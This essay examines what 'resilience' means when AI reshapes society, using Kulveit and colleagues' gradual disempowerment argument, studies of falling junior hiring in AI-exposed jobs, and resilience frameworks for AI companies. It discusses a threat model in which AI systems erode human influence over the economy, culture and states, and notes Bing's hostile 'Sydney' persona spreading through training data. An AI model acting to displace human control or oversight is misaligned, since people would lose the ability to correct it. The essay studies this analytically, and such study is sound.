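In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and workers' pay has made up about 60% for over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and their customers can afford it because they earn money too. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few other jobs to move to. Firms would adopt it because their rivals did. Students and employers stop investing in skills they think AI will soon have, which makes replacement more likely. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified projection, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a decade of good pay would be little reassurance.

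They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A made-up example shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose people control 95 of every 100 units of spending and AI-run companies control 5. If people's spending grows by 2% a year and the companies' by 20%, then after 30 years people spend 81% more than before, but their share of all spending is only 13%. If both groups spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, and the amount of land is fixed, people's share of it also falls from 95% to 13%. They have more manufactured goods but far less land for homes and farms.

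The calculation assumes that people don't control what the companies spend. If people owned the companies and could direct the profits, their share wouldn't fall this way. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. They cite England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Their account of culture is evolutionary. Ideas, customs and stories compete to spread, and some help the people who hold them while others spread at their expense. Until now, all of them needed human hosts. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others, which limited the harm it could do. AI can write, recommend and respond to cultural material, so an idea might now spread mainly because machines reproduce it easily. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile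 character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but usefulness to people was not the reason Sydney spread.

States depend on people for taxes, staff and force. Any soldier can refuse an order, and rulers can't treat soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow them or stand aside while others did. An automated security force would remove both checks, and might predict and stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier" states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes. Rulers of rentier states can buy the loyalty of the elite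 and the army, and citizens have less power over them.

### How a loss in one domain spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three domains may not keep one another in check, because the influence they have on one another can be harmful as well as helpful. A government can regulate a market, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes.

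A small calculation shows how much depends on these links. Suppose AI's direct effect is to cost people 10 points of influence in each domain, and each point lost in one domain costs them a further k points in each of the other two. The loss in each domain settles at

10 / (1 − 2k)

With k = 0.2, people lose 17 points of influence in each domain, and with k = 0.4 they lose 50. At k = 0.5 the losses never settle, and people end up with no influence. Harm also spreads to domains that AI doesn't directly affect. If AI directly affects only the economy and k is 0.4, people lose 21 points there and 14 each in culture and the state. But k could be negative. If each point lost in one domain led people to win back 0.2 points in each of the others, the loss in each domain would settle at 7 points.

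Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why k should be positive but don't estimate it. One reason is that a correction can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to people who have lost their jobs, it repairs some of the economic damage. But the citizens now depend on the government for money, and the government no longer depends on them.

### Would people's rights outlast their usefulness?

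Norway has large oil revenues and is a stable democracy, so income from elsewhere doesn't always free a government from its citizens. But it is only a partial counterexample, because Norway still taxes its people and needs them to work. Pensioners are perhaps a closer one. Most have stopped working, and many democracies still treat them well, because they vote and because younger people love some of them and expect to be old themselves. The argument mostly depends on whether this would carry over to a society that needed hardly anybody's work. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the tie is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also means nobody has tested how much depends on it.

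Jedlička, who thinks such accounts underrate resistance, borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those who hold back lose to those who adopt the technology. Suppose two countries have equal economies, and one limits AI and grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 5%. After 30 years the cautious country has 30% of their combined output. That is a real loss, but the country isn't helpless, and its citizens may think the limits are worth it. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI would work much better if countries agreed on them, and would otherwise mostly gain time.

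### What return speed would register

Suppose an AI system runs a city's electricity supply. After a storm cuts 40% of the supply, the system restores it in two days, where human managers used to take five. If repairs proceed at a steady rate, the area of the resilience triangle falls from 100 percent-days to 40, so by this measure the city has become much more resilient. The measure doesn't capture that residents who object to the order in which the system reconnected their districts may have nobody to complain to.

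Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment in similar terms. An AI-run state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and it might still hold elections. Output could rise quickly while a growing share of it went to purposes that people hadn't chosen. A researcher who studied how such a society recovered from recessions or power cuts would probably find nothing wrong.

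Return speed could reveal the loss of control if researchers timed something else, such as how long a citizen needs to get a mistaken tax demand cancelled. If the usual time rose from three months to two years, people would have become less able to correct mistakes, even if the tax office processed every tax return within a day. However, this measure would miss the most important cases, because when nobody can correct an error, there is no recovery to time.

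### A state that is hard to leave

Kulveit and colleagues use the phrase "effectively irreversible" in their summary, which suggests a shift into another basin of attraction. But they list thresholds and tipping points among the questions that still need research, and don't claim to have found any.

Lost influence could be hard to recover because the new arrangement sustains itself. A government that no longer needs its citizens can block the reforms that would make it need them again, which would be hysteresis. Influence could also be hard to recover because competition never lets up, so any firm or country that gave work back to people would fall behind. In that case there may be only one stable state, which competitive pressure has moved. An agreement among all countries to limit AI could then restore people's influence, but it would come too late if the new arrangement already sustained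 itself.

The calculation with k has no second stable state when k is below 0.5, because people's influence returns in full once the direct effect of AI ends. Mutual reinforcement can therefore make a loss much larger without making it permanent. A claim that the loss is permanent needs another reason, and the self-protecting government is the best candidate Kulveit and colleagues offer.

### Losing the ability to notice and correct

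Of the three meanings, adaptive capacity seems to fit gradual disempowerment best. This is an interpretation, since Kulveit and colleagues don't present their argument as one about resilience, and the word comes up when they quote Kasirzadeh. But several of their points are about learning and correction. They expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt to it. They say societies need time to develop cultural "antibodies", as they did with spam and the pull of social media, and that AI could bring subtler versions of these problems faster than people can learn to deal with them. They also warn that disempowerment may undermine "our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". For example, someone who gets news and legal advice from AI systems may depend on those same systems to find out what is wrong with them.

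Other parts of the paper don't fit this reading. The tie that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues depends on people being needed, which is different from being able to learn or organise. A union's members might be well informed, trust one another and be able to call a strike within a day, but if the owner can run the factory without them, the strike achieves nothing. One could stretch "adaptive capacity" to include the bargaining power they have lost, but then a single term would cover two losses with different causes. Training might help workers who no longer understand what is happening to them, but it would do little for those who understand it and have no leverage.

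Absolute disempowerment doesn't fit well either, because people who can't afford food have suffered a direct harm, whether or not they have become less able to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues also don't think that more control for individuals is always better. They suggest that a direct democracy might be more exposed to harmful cultural shifts.

A society run largely by AI might adapt very well, rewriting regulations overnight and rerouting supplies before a shortage began. If AI systems count among the "actors" in Walker and colleagues' definition, the whole society's capacity to adapt could rise while people's part in it shrank to nothing.

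### Whose resilience, and is it wanted?

Researchers who study cities and disasters often ask "resilience for whom?" because a measure that protects one group can leave another worse off. A sea wall may protect a business district but push the water towards poorer streets nearby. In a rentier state, oil money makes the regime resilient, which benefits the ruling elite but harms citizens who want to replace it. As Carpenter and colleagues pointed out about dictatorships, people may be better off without a highly resilient system.

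Kulveit and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss history. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised mass murder. But they still depended on people, who therefore kept some influence over them, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI removes that dependence, a terrible system could last much longer. On this view, the danger is partly that AI would make bad arrangements more resilient.

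The earlier model of reviewers can represent this if x stands for people's influence over their government. The government is fully accountable at x = 1 and captured at x = 0, and a is the threshold between them. An accountable government, like a healthy journal, can recover from any loss of influence smaller than 1 − a, while a captured one stays captured after any gain smaller than a. At a = 0.2, a movement that wins back a quarter of people's influence eventually restores accountability. If automated policing raises a to 0.6, even a movement that wins back half eventually loses its gains. Raising a therefore makes an accountable government less resilient and a captured one more resilient.

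A defender of the ecologists' usage would reply that none of this counts against the concept. Resilience describes how a system behaves, much as hardness describes a material, and whether anyone should want it is a separate question. This is right about measurement, but the choice of what to measure still isn't neutral. A researcher who studies how well a government withstands protests has taken the government as the thing that persists, and will record a successful uprising as a failure of resilience. Most people will also hear the claim that AI weakens society's resilience as bad news, but on the descriptive meaning, whether it is bad depends on which state is losing resilience and who benefits from that state.

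When the worry is that a bad state will last, it may make sense to keep that state easy to leave. Democracies already do this with elections, which make every government easy to remove, and they protect the elections themselves with strong laws. A similar rule for AI might let a government's power to use it for surveillance lapse every few years unless parliament renews it, or require that human officers carry out arrests, so that somebody can still refuse. The drawback is that such rules also make a good state easy to leave, just as elections let voters remove a competent government.

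### Courts, universities and the press

Kulveit and colleagues say that similar arguments could apply to law and research. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, make a related argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions* about the rule of law, higher education and a free press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine, as distinct from an organisation such as a hospital. They think the great strength of institutions is that they can change without losing people's trust. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded.

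They argue that AI damages this ability in three ways:

- It erodes expertise. People who hand their work to AI get less practice, and colleagues no longer pass on what they know when one takes over from another.
- It cuts short decisions. Suppose a tax agency tells someone that she owes $100,000 because its AI system has found unpaid taxes, and nobody can explain how. She can't argue with the reasoning, and the agency gets no chance to learn that its rule is bad.
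- It isolates people. In a survey they cite about "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for whoever receives it, 42% of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy.

This argument is mostly about adaptive capacity. In a January 2026 draft, Hartzog and Silbey write that institutions which use more AI will become "ossified". They also write that institutions which struggle to change and lack legitimacy "cannot survive", which implies a threshold. But they write that using AI gives an institution "a half-life", which, taken literally, implies gradual decline with no sudden collapse. These are figures of speech, but they would lead a researcher to look for different things. Speed hardly counts in the argument. Hartzog and Silbey grant that slow and expensive institutions lose people's trust, but still regard the efficiency that AI offers as a trap.

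Their evidence supports the separate mechanisms better than it supports the conclusion. The workslop figures are based on people's opinions of their colleagues, which do not show that a university or court can no longer adapt. A study they use to show that AI weakens critical thinking relied on workers' own reports of how much effort they made. One of their footnotes contains a counterexample to the idea that institutions can't resist. When companies offered law schools cheap access to commercial legal databases on condition that the schools trained students to use them, the schools built free public databases instead. Those databases were not AI, but the commercial pressure was similar.

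According to Paul Horwitz's review of the debate in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, thought Hartzog and Silbey had compared AI with ideal institutions instead of real ones. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed advice from AI may be no advice. This again raises the question "for whom?", since AI could weaken the legal profession and still help people the profession never served.

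Horwitz adds that trust in American institutions had been falling for years before AI, and he thinks their leaders had already stopped defending the rules that hold them together. He compares AI to fuel poured on a burning house. The earlier decline makes the effect of AI harder to measure. Suppose public trust in the courts fell from 60% to 50% in the decade before AI and then to 37% in the decade after. If the old trend would have continued without AI, AI can account for only 3 of the last 13 points.

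Hartzog and Silbey also assume that institutions generally exist to help people flourish, so they say little about harmful ones. But a secret police force also has expertise, a hierarchy and settled rules. If AI weakens every institution that relies on it, it should weaken a secret police force as it would a university. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect AI to make such a force more powerful. Both could be right, because a court depends on people accepting its reasons, while a police force that can watch and arrest everyone depends much less on whether anybody believes in it.

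## How the choice of meaning changes the verdict and the remedy

Nobody has measured how much AI has weakened courts or strengthened police forces. Young people's employment is easier to follow because payroll records show it monthly, so it is a good case for comparing what the three meanings of resilience imply.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed occupations, and the least exposed include many jobs in manual labour, cleaning and care.

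If employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is set to 100, then by June 2026 employment of workers aged 22–25 had fallen to 89 in the two groups most exposed to AI and risen to 110 in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%, because 89 is 19% below 110, up from 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but those already in such jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Starting pay hardly changed with exposure. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

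The size of the loss depends on the comparison:

- Young workers in exposed jobs are 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace with young workers in less exposed jobs.
- They are 11% below their own number in November 2022.
- Workers aged 22–25 in all occupations are about 2% below their number in November 2022, because growth in less exposed jobs made up most of the loss.
- Workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations are about 4% above it.

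All four figures come from the same payrolls, and each answers a different version of "resilience of what?"

### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and give several reasons for caution. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimated loss in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Employment in exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, had also risen during the pandemic, to 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020, and was already falling before ChatGPT. It has now fallen 30 points from that peak. About 13 of those points reverse the pandemic rise, which leaves 17 to explain.

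The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers lost 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample but only 2 in the survey, a loss small enough to be due to chance. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services (23 points against 21). They differ most on education, health and public administration, where recent changes to the survey's weighting may explain part of the difference.

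The main rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that AI can do tend to be jobs that people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicts a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

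They also model why a firm might stop hiring juniors. A junior's value to the firm, V, includes the chance of becoming a senior:

V = (b + g · S) / (r + g + q)

Suppose a junior adds b = $5,000 a year after wages and supervision, a senior is worth S = $100,000, and the interest rate is r = 0.05. Suppose also that juniors are promoted at a yearly rate of g = 0.25 and leave at a rate of q = 0.2. A junior's value V is then $60,000. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, juniors make up V/(V + S), or 37.5%, of hires in the model.

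Suppose remote work slows learning, so that g falls to 0.15. V drops to $50,000 and the junior share to 33%. Both drop to the same levels if juniors learn as fast as ever but AI does some of their tasks, so that b falls to zero. An economist who saw only the hiring figures couldn't tell the two firms apart, but the first needs better mentoring, while the second needs a reason to train people whose present work is worth less. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* accordingly calls for employers to redesign hybrid work. Lambert and Schindler think policy would have to be more dramatic if AI were the main cause.

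Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on the payroll data using the same measure of remote work, and their estimate fell only from 18 points to 15. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, because Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job advertisements. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also think the diagnosis of AI is flawed. Interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, are another possible explanation, but the payroll estimate barely changes after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to them.

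The causes of the decline in junior hiring may also be linked. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming notes that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could then read and take over.

Other studies don't settle the matter. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in remote-friendly occupations and no consistent harm from exposure to AI. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the ifo Institute found that full-time employment in Germany among people aged 20–24 in highly exposed occupations had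 fallen by 14% since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The institute's researchers warn that demographic change and longer education may have contributed.

Infobae also reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found no confirmation that AI had disproportionately harmed young people in the 27 member states. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% among young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% among those aged 30–49, drops of about 11% and 13%. Eurofound counted everyone aged 15–29 as young and ranked occupations by how much people actually use AI in them, whereas ifo ranked them by what AI could do.

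Entry into American office work seems to have become harder, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI. If remote work were the only cause, the claim that AI has weakened resilience would fail on all three meanings, though the young people affected would be no better off. The comparison here assumes that AI caused a good part of the difficulty.

### Three verdicts on one gap

| Meaning | What has to persist | Evidence needed | What the figures show so far | Remedy |
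|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering resilience | The usual level of junior hiring | When the disturbance ended, and how long hiring took to return | The gap is still widening, so there is no recovery to time | Temporary hiring subsidies and income support |
| Ecological resilience | An occupation that trains its own successors | Feedback that keeps hiring low even after conditions improve | Fewer entrants, but no shortage of experienced staff yet | Keep the number of trainees above the threshold |
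| Adaptive capacity | People's ability to find or create other routes into skilled work | How quickly young people, colleges and employers change what they do | Growth in less exposed jobs made up about two thirds of the loss | Retraining, and money for new kinds of training post |

Young workers' employment has not recovered at all when measured by return time, but AI tools are still spreading and improving. If that pressure continues, a two-year hiring subsidy would probably raise hiring for two years, and then the gap would reopen. The usual emergency measures would also miss most of the people affected, because redundancy pay and schemes that keep staff on shorter hours help people who have jobs to lose, and this gap consists mainly of people whom firms never hired.

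A claim about ecological resilience needs a reason why low hiring would sustain itself. One possible reason is that today's juniors later train the next ones. If too few come through, the remaining seniors may be too busy to teach, so firms hire even fewer juniors and the occupation can no longer replace its seniors. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in junior hiring would deplete the supply of experienced workers and reduce productivity.

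The number of experienced workers is a slow variable, so we can't yet tell from the payrolls whether this is happening. Suppose careers last 40 years and each year's intake is 19% smaller than before. After five years the occupation has only 2.4% fewer people than it otherwise would, and after 20 years it has 9.5% fewer. The decline is also smooth, and without the feedback from scarce teachers, the occupation would settle at 81% of its former size and could grow again whenever firms chose to hire.

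Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among experienced workers, employment has grown faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. This makes the feedback more worrying, because if most of these workers picked it up as juniors, the workers now doing best learned their skills by a route that is narrowing.

A government could test for a threshold by subsidising trainees in some districts for several years, stopping, and then comparing hiring there with hiring in similar districts that never had a subsidy. If hiring fell straight back, there would probably be a single stable state that AI had moved. If it stayed high for years although employers used AI just as much, that would suggest two stable states. Hiring would also fall back if the subsidy had been too small to cross the threshold, so that result would not rule out a threshold.

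A young person who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer counts as part of the gap, but may have adapted well. About 57% of workers aged 22–25 were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so the 11% fall in those groups cut the age group's employment by about 6 points, and growth elsewhere restored about 4. This is a sign of adaptation, though the payroll data don't show whether the alternative jobs offer good long-term prospects, or whether colleges have changed their courses. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* mentions work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which groups and places are more likely to adapt if people lose their jobs to AI. That work comes closer to measuring adaptive capacity than any employment total does.

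### Regions with longer records

The American gap is less than four years old. Regional economists have records that cover decades, and they have used "resilience" in ways that differ just as much. *Economic Resilience in Great Britain* contrasts two definitions. Under the first, a resilient region recovers from shocks that throw it off its earlier growth path. Under the second, regions have no equilibrium to return to, and resilience is their ability to adapt and create new paths.

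Even recovery is ambiguous when an economy is growing. Suppose a region with 100,000 jobs normally adds 2% a year. A recession destroys 10,000 jobs, and growth then resumes at 2%. The region is back to 100,000 jobs after a little over five years, which looks like a recovery. But after ten years it has about 110,000 jobs, whereas its old path would have given it 122,000. It will stay 10% below that path as long as it grows at 2%. To rejoin the path within ten years, it would have to grow by about 3.1% a year.

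Martin argues in *Regional Economic Resilience, Hysteresis and Recessionary Shocks* that economists should combine resilience with hysteresis to understand how regions react to recessions. Economists often use "hysteresis" more loosely than ecologists do, to mean any lasting effect of a temporary shock. The region in the example has hysteresis in the economists' sense, whether or not it crossed a threshold, because the recession is over and the lost jobs have not come back.

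In four recessions between 1971 and 2010, 12 British regions differed mainly in how hard they were hit at first, and less in how they recovered. In the terms Walker and colleagues use for ecosystems, the regions differed mainly in resistance. Ranking them by speed of recovery would therefore miss most of what distinguished them.

American factory towns are a case where the disturbance stopped growing long ago. China's exports rose steeply after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the pressure on American manufacturers levelled off in 2010. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, by how much they competed with Chinese imports. In 2019, the more exposed zones still had less manufacturing employment, a smaller share of people with jobs, and lower income per person.

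Over the whole period, import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the total fall, implying a total of about 2.8 points. According to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*, the benefits to the American economy as a whole, including cheaper consumer goods, were positive but small. Yet even when Autor and colleagues used high estimates of what consumers gained, a substantial fraction of commuting zones seemed to have become poorer in absolute terms.

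The exposed zones did very badly when measured by return time, since they had not recovered after nine years. But Chinese imports had only levelled off, so much of what looks like slow recovery may be adjustment to continuing pressure.

The persistence of the job losses doesn't establish a threshold either, because nobody has seen whether employment would return if imports fell back. The record is equally consistent with a single stable level of employment that trade has lowered. A temporary tariff might restore the lost jobs permanently if there were two stable levels, but it would help only while it lasted if there were one.

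The evidence about adaptation is more direct. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the study, notes that economists had expected people to move to places with better jobs, but that this mostly didn't happen. This suggests helping people move, train or start new businesses, although the figures don't show why people stayed. Some may have lacked money, and others may have preferred to live near their families.

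Moving would also have changed what the figures meant. Take a town of 100 adults, 60 of them in work. If six jobs disappear, the employment rate falls to 54%. If ten adults without work then leave, 54 of the remaining 90 have jobs, and the rate is back to 60% although no jobs have returned. The people may have adapted well, but the town has lost a tenth of its adults, so a mayor and an economist could disagree about whether it has recovered.

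### What policy documents mean by the word

Policy writing on AI usually combines the three meanings in one definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and organisations, defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Ecological resilience covers resisting and absorbing, engineering resilience covers recovering, and adaptive capacity covers adapting. The phrase "shocks and harms" also includes both temporary disturbances and ongoing pressures.

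A broad definition is useful here because the contributors disagree about collapse. Kasirzadeh expects accumulated harms to end in one, while Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects a loss of control without a collapse. They could hardly have agreed on a definition that required a threshold. But a government can't use the broad definition to work out which ability it lacks or which to pay for first.

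The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and co-authors proposed in 2025, divides resilience into parts that researchers can score. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, describe the original, which used Australia as its example, and extend it from countries to companies. It has three parts:

- Vulnerability consists of background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk, such as poor public health.
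- Coping capacity consists of the resources to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services.
- Adaptive capacity consists of longer-term measures, such as public policies, that reduce or prepare for risks.

Coping capacity combines two meanings of resilience. An ambulance service may determine both how many casualties a city can handle before its hospitals fail and how quickly the city gets back to normal. A single score for both would hide the weakness of a service that is fast on ordinary days but collapses in a disaster.

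Simons and colleagues drew up 16 indicators for companies that sell AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Four concern vulnerability, including how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without approval. These affect how large a failure could be, but none measures how large a failure society could withstand. Four concern coping: stopping an agent, recording what it did, sending risky decisions to a person, and repairing the damage. These mainly serve engineering resilience. A company could time at least two of these responses, for example the minutes needed to halt an agent and the days needed to compensate a customer.

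The other eight indicators fall under adaptive capacity, but most measure something else. Simons and colleagues assigned practices to the three parts by asking whether each mainly affected background vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention of harm, and they classed prevention as "adaptive". Testing a model before release, giving each agent a verified identity and setting risk limits all help prevent failures. Only some of the indicators come close to adaptive capacity as Walker and colleagues mean it. Public reporting of incidents does, because others can learn from the reports, and so do rewards for outsiders who find faults and tools that let customers change how agents behave.

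In the test case, Simons and colleagues coded 142 excerpts from 21 of Microsoft's public documents and found that adaptive capacity dominated the company's profile. The stronger areas included identity controls, capability tests and security products, where resilience and product strategy align. Public reporting of incidents, commitments to shut systems down and repair for people harmed were among the weaker ones. A reader who knows the term "adaptive capacity" from ecology might therefore wrongly conclude that Microsoft mainly helps society to learn and change. Simons and colleagues also relied on what Microsoft discloses and couldn't check whether it does what it describes.

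In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and co-authors assume that powerful AI will spread and ask how society can adapt to reduce the harm from a given amount of it. They propose measures to avoid, defend against or remedy harmful uses. Defences serve ecological resilience and remedies serve recovery, but the paper uses "resilience" to mean society's ability to keep finding and responding to new risks, which is adaptive capacity.

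Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience over restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that limiting powerful models to a few companies would make society depend on those companies and so create single points of failure. The variety and spare capacity they value mostly serve ecological resilience, especially to unforeseen threats. Their case depends partly on their expectation that AI will spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. If it spread in a few years, institutions would have to learn much faster under the same policy.

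Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, and that technology companies have already used it to argue against regulation. Talk of resilience can also shift the burden to people who had no say in how companies introduced AI. For example, a policy of "building resilience" might consist of telling young workers to retrain.

### What a joint definition hides

Recovery is often fastest when everybody uses the same system. Suppose five hospitals rely on AI agents to order medicines, and each system fails twice a year. If all five use one provider, a single repair restores service at every hospital, and each outage lasts a day. If they use five different providers, each provider has fewer engineers and takes three days to fix an outage.

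A hospital with its own provider loses six days a year, compared with two under the shared system, so the shared system is three times better by time lost. But on those two days, all five hospitals stop at once. With separate providers whose faults are independent, three or more hospitals are down together for only about 23 minutes a year on average. Hospitals that still have medicines can usually help one that has run out, but nobody local can help if all five run out.

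The right choice depends on whether hospitals can lend to one another and how long their stocks last. A definition that includes both "absorb" and "recover" makes each option look like a gain in resilience. The journal model has the same trade-off, since faster recovery went with a smaller tolerated loss. Simons and colleagues lean towards variety, since people close to a local failure often know best how to respond. They also note that friction among people with different experience helps reveal problems, whereas many copies of one agent may carry a bad plan through to the end.

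A joint definition also hides the choice between preserving an institution and replacing it. Simons and colleagues follow the original framework in treating transformative capacity as part of adaptive capacity, and concede that this may understate how different the two are. They needed a rule for telling adaptive products from transformative ones, and found that the distinction often depended on an arbitrary judgement of the size of a product's impact. On Walker and colleagues' account, a transformation differs from an adaptation because it creates a system with new variables, whatever its size.

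Averaging the three kinds of resilience can hide a weakness in one of them. If an index gives a country 9 out of 10 for absorbing shocks, 9 for recovering and 3 for adapting, its average is 7, the same as for a country with 7 on each. A government could raise its average by spending everything on protecting existing arrangements, including ones that most citizens would rather be rid of. Simons and colleagues make a similar point about firms with the example of a tobacco company that no recession can hurt.

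This choice arises directly with junior jobs. A subsidy for trainee posts would preserve the old route into a profession, and if there is a threshold, it might save the occupation's ability to train its successors. It would also pay firms to keep giving beginners work that AI can do, and some would then have less reason to invent training that doesn't depend on such work. Funding supervised practice or simulated cases would build a replacement, but if the replacement fails, the old posts may be gone and the people who knew how to train beginners may have retired. A government could fund both for a few years and compare how well each group performs without supervision. It would learn little from the number of trainees alone, since either scheme can fill its places without producing anyone who can do the job.
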